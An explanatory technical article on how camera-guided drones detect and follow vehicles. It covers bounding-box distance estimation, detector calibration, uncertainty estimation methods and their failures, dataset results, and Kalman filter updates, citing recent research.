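# Detection Uncertainty and Flight Control in Drones That Follow Vehicles

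## How a drone finds and follows a vehicle

Vehicle following is a flight mode in which a drone keeps a chosen car, van or truck in its camera's view and stays a set distance from it, called the stand-off distance, without a pilot steering. The vehicle carries no beacon and sends no signal, so all information about it comes from the camera. Many times a second, software finds the vehicle in the camera frame, estimates its position relative to the drone, and turns that estimate into a velocity command.

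Drones follow moving targets for many civil purposes. *A review of current studies on the unmanned aerial vehicle-based moving target* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists traffic management, wildlife surveys, the monitoring of marine animals and floating debris, and search and rescue, where a drone can keep a drifting lifeboat in view. *Leveraging Multi-Object Tracking in Vision-based Target Following for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Ferreira, 2024) adds aerial photography and ship tracking. Police forces also follow vehicles from the air. Several of the systems described below follow people instead of cars, but the steps from camera image to flight command are the same.

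### One control cycle

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a security study of camera-guided drones, divides the control software into two loops. The inner loop runs in the flight controller and keeps the aircraft stable. The outer loop processes images, tracks the target, estimates its distance and passes navigation commands to the inner loop. Detection errors enter through the outer loop. The inner loop cannot catch them, so it executes any well-formed command, even if the command is wrong.

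Each pass through the outer loop starts with a camera frame. An object detector draws rectangular boxes on the frame and gives each box a class label, such as "car", and a detection score between 0 and 1. The detector is often a neural network of the YOLO family, named "You Only Look Once" because it processes the whole picture in a single pass. Software then discards weak candidates. The people-following system in *Closed-Loop Aerial Tracking with Dynamic Detection-Tracking Coordination* (2025) keeps a box only if its score exceeds 0.5 and its width is between 0.2 and 5 times its height.

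The detector usually draws several boxes around the same car. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting any other that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When one car partly hides another, non-maximum suppression may delete the box around one of them. It may also keep a box with less accurate edges than one it deletes, because it chooses by score alone.

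Each box comes from a single frame, so to follow one vehicle, the software has to connect boxes over time into a track, a running estimate of the vehicle's position and motion. It predicts where the vehicle should appear next, commonly with a Kalman filter (a standard method that alternates prediction and correction), and uses an association test to decide whether a new box belongs to the track. If the detector misses the vehicle for a few frames, the software uses the predicted position instead. Li, Chen and Cheng (2019), in *Estimation and Tracking of a Moving Target by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a quadrotor following a car and relied on prediction alone during such gaps. They considered the prediction reliable only for a short time.

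Other drones use a single-object tracker. The operator marks the target once, and the tracker stores the image patch around it as a template. In each later frame, the tracker proposes boxes that resemble the template and outputs the one with the highest confidence. As Xie and colleagues explain, such trackers search only part of the new frame, and the size of that part depends on the previous box. A box that is too small therefore makes the next search area smaller.

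The software then has to locate the target, although it may never calculate a position in space. *NOVA* (2025), a paper on high-speed tracking without GPS, contrasts two ways of steering. Image-based control moves the drone to shrink the gap between where the target appears in the picture and where it should appear. Position-based control first works out where the drone and the target are, then moves the drone toward its desired position. The image-based method is simple but fails when the target leaves the frame. Position-based control handles this better but needs accurate position estimates for both drone and target.

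The cycle ends with a velocity command. In the simulated controller of *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning* (2026), the software computes a reference point where the drone should be. Thirty times a second, it takes the velocity of that point, adds a correction proportional to the drone's distance from it, and limits the resulting speed and acceleration.

All these steps take time. In *Closed-Loop Aerial Tracking with Dynamic Detection-Tracking Coordination*, a small consumer drone sent its video to a separate computer, and the round trip took 764 milliseconds on average. A car at 15 m/s covers more than 11 metres in that time. When the drone responds, its movement changes what the camera records next, so engineers call this a closed loop.

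### From a box to three errors

Xie and colleagues describe control from the two-dimensional box as the most widely adopted strategy in real systems. The drone turns, shifts or climbs to keep the box in the middle of the frame, and flies forward or backward to keep the box the same size. That takes three numbers. *StableTracker* (2025) defines the two for centring as follows, where u and v are the target's pixel coordinates and W and H the width and height of the image:

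horizontal error = 2 × (u − W/2) / W

vertical error = 2 × (v − H/2) / H

The horizontal and vertical errors are 0 when the target is at the centre of the frame and reach −1 or +1 at its edges. The distance error is the distance to the target minus the desired distance. *Learning to Fly* (2026) uses a conventional controller as a baseline. In that controller, the horizontal error turns the drone, the vertical error changes its thrust, and the distance error tilts it forward or back. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar scheme for landing, in which the errors in the box's position and size feed a PID controller. This controller responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and outputs a velocity.

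Estimating direction is the easier part. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) estimated the bearing from a drone to a ground robot using only the bounding box's horizontal centre, area and shape. Their better model had a mean test error of 0.14 degrees on a dataset of 6,169 labelled frames from a motion-capture setup. This figure probably understates the error, because they shuffled individual frames before splitting them into training and test sets, so near-identical frames could appear in both. They also warn that box area is particularly sensitive to partial visibility and detector noise.

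Area matters because a single camera has no direct measure of distance. A car twice as far away looks half as wide and half as tall, so its box has a quarter of the area. Distance is therefore proportional to one over the square root of box area. If the software knows the real area A of the visible side of the vehicle and the camera's focal lengths in pixels, fx and fy, it can compute the distance from the box area a:

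distance = √(A × fx × fy / a)

*Aerial Manipulation with Contact-Aware Onboard Perception and Hybrid Control* (2026) uses this formula for a circular inspection target, and Li and colleagues use an equivalent one for a car. The side of their sedan measures 4.6 by 1.5 metres and their camera has a focal length of about 381 pixels, so a car 20 metres away should fill a box of roughly 88 by 29 pixels. Suppose the drone is set to stay 20 metres from the car, and a hedge hides part of the car, halving the area of the box. The estimated distance rises to 28 metres. The controller then flies the drone forward until the box reaches the expected size, at a true distance of 14 metres. The distance error is now zero, and the controller cannot detect from the three numbers that the drone is 6 metres too close.

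Small errors in the box's area matter less because the square root roughly halves them, so a box 10% too small in area puts the distance estimate off by about 5%. But an error of the same number of pixels matters more at long range. With the same camera, a box three pixels too short adds about 1 metre to the distance estimate when the car is 20 metres away, and more than 12 metres when it is 60 metres away and under ten pixels tall.

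The distance estimate can also be wrong when the box is right. In *Computer Vision Based General Object Following for GPS-denied Multirotor Unmanned Vehicles* (2014), Pestana, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues flew a small quadrotor behind a running person for 45 seconds. Their controller assumed a target of 40 by 30 centimetres, but the real target was 2.2 times smaller in area. The distance estimate was therefore too large by a factor of about 1.5 (the square root of 2.2), at 5 to 10.5 metres when the true range was about 3.5 to 7. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the distance error grew as the car sped up, because the quadrotor tilted forward to keep pace and its camera no longer faced the side of the car squarely.

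### A plain pipeline: AeroDaaS

*AeroDaaS* (Astu, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming framework for drone services, and one of its test cases is a simple vehicle-following pipeline. In the Gazebo simulator, a quadrotor began a survey of three waypoints at a height of 2.5 metres while a small YOLO detector checked its camera images. When the detector found a car after the first waypoint, the drone switched from surveying to following, and a control loop turned the detector's output into navigation commands. The drone followed the car for about 30 metres, until a sharp right turn took the car out of the camera's view, and then went back to finish its survey.

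The car moved at 0.5 m/s, roughly a third of walking pace, to allow reliable detection and tracking. Processing delay hardly matters at that speed, because the car travels less than 2 centimetres in 35 milliseconds, the median processing time in the simulated experiments. A car at 50 km/h would travel about half a metre in that time. The test shows that the software can switch from surveying to following and back, but it is weak evidence that the drone could follow a car in traffic.

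In this example, the drone's course depends on a single detection. If the detector had mistaken a shed for a car, the drone would have left its survey to approach the shed. The same framework has a search-and-rescue mode in which a detection deletes the remaining waypoints and the drone does not return to them, so a false detection would end the original search. Astu and colleagues tested that mode outdoors with a person in a hazard vest.

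### Four meanings of confidence

People use the word "confidence" for the answers to four different questions, and a single score rarely answers them all.

A detector can draw a box where there is no object. Ferreira shows a frame in which a detector set to accept low scores boxed a shadow as a person. Raising the score threshold removes many such boxes, but it also removes some real targets that are small or faint.

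A detector may find a real object but put it in the wrong class. *Self-supervised cross-modality learning for uncertainty-aware object detection and recognition* (2024) gives the example of a cyclist classified as a pedestrian, and notes that earlier work on detector uncertainty dealt mostly with location. A drone that follows cars could similarly mistake a trailer or a shipping container for a car.

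An ordinary detection score indicates little about how accurately a box is placed. A box can score 0.95 and still cut off the vehicle's bonnet. Because distance is calculated from the edges of the box, uncertainty about its location is the kind that most directly affects the separation between drone and vehicle. Some detectors estimate this uncertainty. *UncTrack* (2025) cites Gaussian YOLOv3, which predicts it for each box.

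A drone can detect vehicles accurately and still follow the wrong one. Two white vans can both receive high scores as vehicles and well-placed boxes while the track switches from one to the other. Ferreira compared two tracking programs, BoT-SORT and ByteTrack, and preferred BoT-SORT because it changed the target's identity number much less often, although it needed more computation.

Some systems score several cues separately and combine them in a weighted sum. *Closed-Loop Aerial Tracking with Dynamic Detection-Tracking Coordination* gives a weight of 0.4 to the detection score, 0.3 to similarity of appearance, 0.2 to overlap with the target's earlier box and 0.1 to agreement with its predicted motion. The target counts as present if the total exceeds 0.5. High scores on some cues can therefore outweigh very low scores on others. A look-alike with 0.9 for detection and 0.6 for appearance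 already reaches 0.54, so it would pass even if it were nowhere near the target's expected position. If the real target is out of sight, the system can start tracking the look-alike instead.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers also sort uncertainty by its cause. *UncTrack* defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which reflect what it has or has not learned.

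Motion blur is an example of aleatoric uncertainty. When a drone manoeuvres hard, the image smears and the edges of the car spread over several pixels, which makes visual features unreliable, as *NOVA* describes. Li and colleagues give an example of epistemic uncertainty. They had trained their detector to work well from one side of the car. When the quadrotor tilted, the car appeared at an unfamiliar angle and detection failed more often, even though the simulated image could be sharp.

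The two causes call for different remedies. Li and colleagues proposed adding training images from other angles, which would help with the problem they found. More training cannot restore detail that a blurred frame never captured, but slower flight or a shorter exposure might preserve it. A detection score alone does not distinguish between the two causes, and it can stay high in an unfamiliar scene. Neural networks can also be accurate on average but poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right.

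### What the drone can do about low confidence

*Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) separates predicting a heading accurately from deciding whether to issue that prediction as a command, two problems that designers often treat as one. A predictor with a low average error can still produce a bad heading in a particular second.

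| Response | What changes in the loop | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the measurement | An uncertain box moves the track less | The track lags if the vehicle really has turned |
| Withhold the command | A command gate blocks the new command and a fallback applies | The fallback grows out of date as the vehicle moves |
| Slow down | The speed limit drops | The vehicle may get away |
| Keep more distance | The stand-off distance grows | The box shrinks, so the distance estimate gets worse |
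| Change controller | A simpler mode, such as hovering, takes over | Following stops |
| Search again | The detector looks for the target afresh | It may find a different vehicle |
| Ask a person | An operator confirms or reselects the target | The answer takes time and needs a working radio link |

Every one of these needs a signal that something is wrong. A confident error supplies none, and the drone carries on following.

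Working systems handle uncertain detections in several ways. *UTrack* (2024) measures a detector's aleatoric uncertainty and uses it when matching boxes to tracks, which improved tracking. Xie and colleagues' test drone acts on the tracker's output only when the tracker's confidence exceeds a threshold. Ahmari and colleagues' system uses no detection score. It checks the size of the box and the steadiness of recent headings before following a new prediction. If the check fails, the system repeats the last command or moves that command part of the way towards the new prediction.

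Pestana and colleagues made the drone hover when it had lost the target for more than 200 milliseconds, until the tracker found the target again. Hovering works better for following a pedestrian who steps behind a tree than a car on an open road, which at 15 m/s travels 30 metres in two seconds. The baseline controller in *Learning to Fly* drops its visual commands when the target is not visible and only keeps the aircraft stable. In *Closed-Loop Aerial Tracking with Dynamic Detection-Tracking Coordination*, a low total score clears the stored motion history and schedules a new detection within ten frames.

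Xie and colleagues note that an operator can reselect the target after the tracker loses it. In the disaster-survey test of Astu and colleagues, a remote user watched the video and added three waypoints while the simulated drone was flying. An operator who watches only for low confidence scores will miss the same high-scoring errors as the software, so the operator also needs to see the video and the box the tracker draws.

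## What recorded images show about detection scores

The simplest way to check detection scores is to use recorded images. People mark every target by hand. Researchers then run the detector over the images and compare its boxes and scores with the marks. The test is inexpensive, other researchers can repeat it, and it puts no aircraft at risk.

### How researchers measure calibration

If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of its boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a real target. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the boxes into bins by score. In each bin they take the difference between the average score and the precision, which is the share of boxes that are correct. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins that hold more boxes:

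ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, and N is the total number of boxes. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on a set of road images. Eighty of them have an average score of 0.90, and 64 of those contain a vehicle, so the precision is 0.80 and the difference is 0.10. The other 20 have an average score of 0.55, and 12 contain a vehicle, so the precision is 0.60 and the difference is 0.05.

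ECE = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09

Scores are too high in the upper bin and too low in the lower bin, and both errors add to the ECE. The upper bin matters more for a drone that follows vehicles because it contains 16 confident errors, which are boxes with scores around 0.90 and no vehicle inside.

Suppose the same images also show 50 vehicles that the detector missed. The ECE is still 0.09, because a missed vehicle has no box and therefore no score to put in a bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) concludes that missed detections need separate treatment for this reason. Researchers cannot count correct non-detections either, because an empty road has no definite number of places where the detector rightly drew nothing. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) therefore uses precision instead of accuracy in its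 version of the measure, D-ECE, which can also sort boxes by their position in the frame. Another variant, LaECE, accounts for how well each box fits its target, but *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that missed targets affect neither measure.

The result also depends on which boxes count as correct. Most tests require an overlap (intersection over union) of at least 0.5 with the hand-marked box. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared detectors on everyday photographs and found all of them miscalibrated. Faster R-CNN and FCOS had similar calibration errors at an overlap of 0.5, but FCOS had a much lower error at 0.75. A drone that uses the edges of the box to calculate distance needs the stricter standard.

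### Methods for estimating uncertainty

Temperature scaling adjusts the scores after training. Each score begins as a number z of any size, which the function 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts to a value between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling first divides z by a constant, T. Engineers choose T on a separate set of labelled images so that the scores match how often the detections are correct as closely as possible. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. This adds almost no computation onboard. The order of the boxes stays the same, so a shed that scored higher than a car still does. Temperature scaling only corrects a general tendency to score too high or too low, and does not estimate aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

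Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and process the same frame several times, with different units switched off each time. Software then groups the boxes that belong to the same object, averages their scores and measures how much the results vary. The results should vary little on scenes like those in the training data and more on unfamiliar ones.

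In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) compared dropout with a variant that skips whole blocks of the network instead of single units. They used everyday photographs and 20 passes per image. For the detector YOLOv8x, the ECE was 0.060 with dropout and 0.035 with the variant, though the variant found objects slightly less accurately. According to the paper's supplement, processing time grows in proportion to the number of passes. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds on a drone's computer, 20 passes take 600 milliseconds.

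An ensemble also estimates epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several copies of the detector from different random starting points, run them all on each frame and measure how much they disagree. Five copies need five times the training and five times the computing in flight. *Budget-Aligned Epistemic Uncertainty for Onboard UAV Trajectory Prediction* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs less computing, applied to predicting a drone's path. It runs one network once and estimates how far the input lies from the training data. In simulation it was about 4.6 times faster than a five-member ensemble. In a hard scenario with long sensor outages, the probability of getting through an outage safely was 0.92 with the one-pass method and 0.45 with the ensemble. Path prediction is a different task from detection, but the result shows that more computing does not guarantee a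 better estimate. Researchers have nevertheless used the disagreement of five detectors to switch between flight controllers.

Gaussian box outputs estimate aleatoric uncertainty. For each of the four numbers that define a box, the network outputs a predicted value μ and a variance σ². During training, each number adds a penalty that depends on the true value t:

penalty = (t − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

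A larger variance shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. For an error of 4 pixels, the penalty is 8 if σ is 1 pixel, about 1.9 if σ is 4 pixels and about 3.0 if σ is 20 pixels. The penalty is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so training pushes the network to output a σ close to its typical error on similar images. Outputting σ adds little computing time. On a Jetson Orin AGX, a computer small enough for a drone, *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) measured 106.73 milliseconds per image without uncertainty outputs and 107.43 milliseconds with them. That network estimated the position and orientation of objects, but a vehicle detector would need similar additional layers.

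Evidential outputs are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. With two classes, vehicle and background, software adds 1 to each amount and sums the results to get S. The probability of a vehicle is its evidence plus 1, divided by S, and the uncertainty, known as vacuity, is 2 / S. A box with 3 units of evidence for a vehicle and none for background has a vehicle probability of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.40. A box with 39 units for a vehicle and 9 for background has the same probability but a vacuity of 0.04.

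At high scores this distinction largely disappears. A probability of 0.95 requires S to be at least 20, because the background class always contributes at least 1, so vacuity cannot exceed 0.1. If the network produces a lot of evidence for a vehicle where no vehicle exists, the box gets both a high score and a low vacuity.

Researchers disagree on which kind of uncertainty is more useful in flight. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses aleatoric uncertainty to set the width of error bounds by conformal prediction. It argues that aleatoric uncertainty is more useful because it rises with occlusion, distance and poor image quality, while epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training improves and so reveals less about individual images. This argument is convincing for a well-trained detector in familiar surroundings, but less convincing for a drone that flies somewhere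 new.

The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seem to measure different things. On a video of pedestrians with 2,878 detections, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.048 between them. Average epistemic uncertainty was 0.57 for the smallest YOLOv8 model and 0.24 for the largest. Drones often carry small models to save computing power, so their detections may have more epistemic uncertainty than tests of large models suggest.

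### Small vehicles, darkness and occlusion

VisDrone and UAVDT are the standard collections of drone images for testing detectors and trackers. VisDrone shows people and vehicles, and UAVDT shows mostly vehicles. *HiMoTrack* (Yan, November 2026) reported a multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) of 64.6% on UAVDT and 62.4% on VisDrone. MOTA is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed targets, false boxes and identity switches) to hand-marked targets, counted over all frames. On UAVDT, these errors came to about 35% of the marked targets. Yan attributes such errors to small targets, frequent occlusion, motion blur and changing viewpoints.

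MOTA counts a false box with a score of 0.95 the same as one that barely passes the threshold, so it does not measure how many errors had high scores. Other work on the same images shows that the wrong box often gets the highest score. *CLSC DETR* (2026) describes a detector that ranks candidate boxes partly by how well they are likely to fit. The ranking step reorders the candidates without adding new ones. The detector's average precision (a summary of how many targets it finds and how many of its boxes are correct) was 3.0 points higher than an earlier detector's on UAVDT and 1.5 points higher on VisDrone.

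The most detailed evidence on calibration for very small targets concerns people. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tested a small YOLO detector on HIT-UAV, a set of thermal images taken from drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. The average person fills 0.09% of the image. At this size, the overlap rule rejects boxes that are good enough for many purposes. If a marked box is 4 by 12 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels too far to one side and 1 pixel too high, the overlap is 0.30 and the prediction counts as wrong. The same shift with a marked box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an overlap of 0.87. A drone could follow either predicted box, because the centre is almost right and the area is exactly right.

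Zhang and Su also judged boxes by how much their centres and sizes differed from those of the marked boxes, instead of by overlap. Where no other person was close enough to cause confusion, 83.8% of the boxes that failed the overlap rule passed this test. Some of the calibration error that researchers report for distant vehicles may therefore come from the overlap rule rather than the scores.

Training with the overlap rule can even make calibration worse. When Zhang and Su added a training penalty for scores that did not match overlap, calibration error rose in all three groups of test images. In the group where people stood out least from their surroundings, it rose from 0.0689 to 0.0761. With a penalty based on the distance-based test instead, the error in that group was 0.0711, still higher than with no penalty. When calibration was also measured by the distance-based test, the detector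 trained with the distance-based penalty did slightly better than the unpenalised one in two groups and slightly worse in the third.

For the detector with the overlap penalty, temperature scaling reduced the error on the same images from 0.0761 to 0.0718 where people stood out least, but increased it from 0.0682 to 0.0831 where they stood out most. A single value of T cannot correct groups of images that need different adjustments. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, reduced the error in all three groups. It replaces each score using a table fitted to labelled images, and engineers must refit that table when the camera, the flying height or the kind of scene changes.

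The way researchers average calibration error can reverse how groups of images rank. Zhang and Su found the lowest error, 0.0385, in the images where people stood out least when they gave every box equal weight. The same images had the highest error, 0.0728, when they gave every image equal weight and took box fit into account. In these images, 78.6% of the boxes were false, most of them with very low scores. A false box with a score of 0.01 counts as almost perfectly calibrated, so averaging over thousands of them can hide a few serious errors.

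Darkness is a separate problem, and engineers often add a thermal camera to deal with it. DroneVehicle, a dataset from 2020, contains 28,439 pairs of ordinary and infrared images of vehicles on city streets, in residential areas and in car parks, taken by day and by night. The paper that introduced it also describes an early detector that weighted the two cameras by uncertainty. The detector calculated the weights from the brightness of the ordinary image and the overlap between boxes in the two images, and this improved detection in low light. In later systems, the network learns to output an uncertainty instead.

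Learned uncertainty can also fail at night. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, gave a detector both Gaussian and evidential outputs and tested it on paired thermal and ordinary video. The targets were small drones, not vehicles. Uncertainty should rise as boxes get worse, but for the thermal camera in low light, worse boxes tended to have lower uncertainty. The hardest videos were those in which the drone was nearly as warm as its background. Every method had a calibration error of at least 0.141 on these videos, compared with 0.057 for the combined cameras over the whole test set. The result for occlusion comes from only two videos, too few to support a conclusion.

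### New backgrounds, weather and viewpoints

In *DrIFT*, Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to test what happens when conditions differ from those in training. The targets are again small drones. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector on computer-generated winter images, with the camera on the ground and the target against the sky, then tested it on other kinds of images and measured uncertainty with a form of Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows results for targets against the sky. Average precision is in per cent, and the last two columns compare each set with images like those in training.

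| Test images | Average precision | Dropout uncertainty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 67.1 | baseline | baseline |
| Real camera | 9.5 | 49% higher | 6 times higher |
| Rain | 75.8 | 8% higher | 31 times higher |
| Fog | 98.7 | 24% higher | 7 times higher |
| Camera in the air | 35.6 | 20% higher | 8 times higher |
| Camera in the air, snow | 19.8 | 35% higher | 32 times higher |

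Uncertainty rose with every change, so it indicated unfamiliar conditions, but it was a poor predictor of how much accuracy would fall. It rose more in simulated fog, where the detector found more targets than before, than it did when the camera moved into the air and average precision fell by almost half. A drone that slowed down whenever uncertainty increased would slow down unnecessarily in the simulated fog.

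The background mattered even more. Against trees, average precision fell from 67.1% to 0.2%, although everything else matched the training images. On real images with trees behind the target, average precision was 0.1%, yet calibration error was the lowest of any set Dadboud and colleagues tested. Calibration error can be misleading here because it does not count missed targets, and the detector missed almost all of them. A vehicle that drives from an open road into woodland may cause the same kind of failure, and the drone's calibration error would not reveal it.

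Scores can also change when only the background does. Zhang and Su cut people out of thermal images in which they stood out poorly and pasted them, pixel for pixel, into images in which people usually stood out well. The scores rose by 0.15 on average compared with pasting into similar images, and fell by 0.11 when people were moved the other way. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 44 and 36 people were pasted, respectively. But a rise of 0.15 is enough to take a score from 0.45 to 0.60, past a threshold of 0.5, even though the target's pixels are unchanged.

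Newer detectors do not solve the problem. Müller and colleagues tested three detectors on photographs taken in bad weather and on paintings, sketches and tattoos of familiar objects. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probabilities are furthest from 0 and 1. YOLOv8x with Monte Carlo dropout had an average precision of 0.499 on ordinary photographs and 0.156 on tattoos, but its entropy was only about 22% higher on tattoos. In bad weather, which is closer to what a drone encounters, its average precision was 0.413 and its entropy was 9% higher than on ordinary photographs. The entropy of Faster R-CNN, an older and less accurate detector, nearly doubled between photographs and tattoos. Part of the difference between the detectors may come from the formula, because for YOLOv8x the researchers averaged entropy over all classes, most of which have probabilities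 close to zero in any image. Either way, YOLOv8x's entropy changed too little to be of much use to a command gate with a fixed entropy limit.

### Confident errors when the target is absent

The clearest test of confident error is a video in which the target disappears, because any box the tracker outputs while the target is absent is wrong. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports this test on 50 thermal videos of small drones. The target was absent from 1,735 of the 56,301 frames.

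Their system pairs a tracker with a YOLO detector that searches the whole image. The detector takes over and searches again if the tracker's own uncertainty estimate exceeds 0.2 or the tracker classifies the region as background. Golovchits and colleagues left the tracker unchanged and compared an ordinary detector with an evidential one. Accuracy in the table is mainly the average overlap with the marked target, with credit for correctly reporting that the target is absent and a penalty for missing it when it is present.

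| Detector | Accuracy | Tracker in control, target absent | Boxes output, target absent | Tracker ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 5.5% of frames | 80 | 0.041 |
| Ordinary, temperature scaling | 0.572 | 5.5% of frames | 80 | 0.041 |
| Evidential | 0.562 | 17.4% of frames | 290 | 0.036 |
| Evidential, limit on vacuity | 0.547 | 7.3% of frames | 117 | 0.040 |

With the evidential detector, the tracker stayed in control in 302 of the 1,735 frames without a target, and it output a box in 282 of those. These boxes were confident errors, because the tracker's uncertainty was within its limit and there was nothing to follow. Overall, false boxes appeared in about 17% of the frames without a target, compared with 5% for the ordinary detector.

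The change had little effect on the other columns. Accuracy fell by just 0.010, because the target was absent from only 3% of frames, and the tracker's calibration error improved. An engineer who chose between the two detectors by calibration error would have picked the one with more than three times as many false boxes. A limit on the detector's vacuity removed most of the additional false boxes, but it lowered accuracy further and blocked 17 correct detections for every false one.

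Temperature scaling cut the detector's calibration error from 0.866 to 0.394 but changed none of the tracker's decisions. The error was unusually high because, unlike ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), it included frames in which the detector found nothing, with a score of zero assigned to each. The fitting procedure set the temperature, T, to 200, the highest value allowed. This reduced the error by moving every score to about 0.5, which made the scores nearly meaningless.

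In a second experiment, Golovchits and colleagues tested whether vacuity separates false boxes from correct ones better than the ordinary score does. They used 121 videos from a dataset recorded with ordinary and infrared cameras. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen false box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over all boxes, vacuity reached 0.96 to 0.97 and the score about 0.96. But 85% of all boxes were false, and most of those had low scores that any threshold would remove. Among boxes with a score of at least 0.3, vacuity reached only 0.82 and the score 0.87. The ranges of statistical error overlap, so vacuity may not be worse, but this result gives no reason to prefer it.

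Evidential outputs can also disrupt the software that uses them. In one version of the system, replacing the standard outputs with evidential ones reduced MOTA on the ordinary camera from 64.28 to 0.02. The detector still found targets, but almost none of their scores passed the fixed threshold of 0.3. Other versions with evidential outputs kept working, and Golovchits and colleagues did not establish what caused the drop. But in a third experiment, evidential training raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.2% in deciding whether a short clip of video, sound and radio signals contained a drone.

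Suttorp and colleagues gave their system a gate that outputs a box only if the evidence favours a drone and uncertainty is below a limit. They tried limits from 0.05 to 0.95 on 67 videos. In frames where the evidence favoured a drone, the uncertainty of their main method never exceeded 0.046, so even the lowest limit blocked no boxes. Yet the evidence favoured a drone in about 22% of the frames that had none. Frames without a drone were rare, roughly one in 45, which may be why the network did not learn to recognise them well.

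On the combined cameras, the box variance from the Gaussian outputs was better at finding badly placed boxes. It ranked bad boxes above good ones with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for evidential uncertainty. With the thermal camera alone, evidential uncertainty did better, at 0.76 compared with 0.56. An engineer would therefore need to test both signals on the camera the drone will carry. The two-camera system processed about 40 frames per second, but on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that is far too large and uses far too much power for a small drone.

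### What recordings leave out

In a recording, a wrong box has no effect on the next frame. If the detector briefly mistakes a van for the car the drone is following, the car stays in view, and the detector may find it again a moment later. In flight, the drone turns towards the van, and the car may leave the picture, which makes the error last much longer. A drone that approaches a doubtful target also gets a larger image of it and may correct the mistake. An error rate from recordings is therefore not even an upper limit for the error rate in flight.

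Error rates also don't show how errors are distributed over time. At 30 frames per second, a ten-minute flight produces 18,000 frames, so an error rate of 1% means 180 wrong frames. If these are scattered, the tracker can fill in most of them with predicted positions, but 180 wrong frames in a row last six seconds, during which the car may turn or stop. Real errors tend to cluster. In the clip experiment by Golovchits and colleagues, the evidential systems' errors were concentrated in 4 to 8 of the 33 test clips.

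Long absences are also rare in recordings. In the videos used by Suttorp and colleagues, the target was typically out of view for 28 frames at a time, or about one second. A car that passes under a wide bridge or waits behind a building can be out of sight for much longer, and the drone meanwhile keeps moving, following whatever its tracker outputs.

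## How much an uncertain detection should move the drone

A drone that flew straight towards the latest detection would react to every detection error, so the Kalman filter moves its predicted position only part of the way towards each new detection. The size of this correction depends on the variances of the prediction and the detection. Because the drone steers by the corrected estimate, these variances largely determine how much a single uncertain detection can move it.

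### The Kalman update

Consider a vehicle's position along a straight road. The filter predicts a position x with variance P, and the detector supplies a measured position z with variance R. The Kalman filter then calculates:

gain K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K × (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The gain lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the detection, and close to 0 when the detection is much less certain.

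Suppose the prediction has a variance of 4 m² (a standard deviation of 2 metres), and a new detection puts the vehicle 5 metres ahead of its predicted position. If the detection has a variance of 1 m², the gain is 0.8 and the estimate moves 4 metres. If it has a variance of 16 m², the gain is 0.2 and the estimate moves 1 metre. The variance of the estimate falls in both cases, to 0.8 m² with the precise detection and 3.2 m² with the less precise one.

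Most trackers estimate both position and velocity. If one bad bounding box jumps forward, the vehicle's estimated speed rises too, so the drone can accelerate as well as shift its aim.

### The association test

The association test comes before the update. It divides the square of the jump by the combined variance:

d² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

If the variances are correct, d² is below 3.84 for 95% of detections of the right vehicle. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (Ahmed and Frémont, 2026) uses a three-dimensional version of d² for simulated drones that track floating containers. Each detection goes to the track with the lowest d², provided that value is within a set limit. A detection that matches no track starts a new one.

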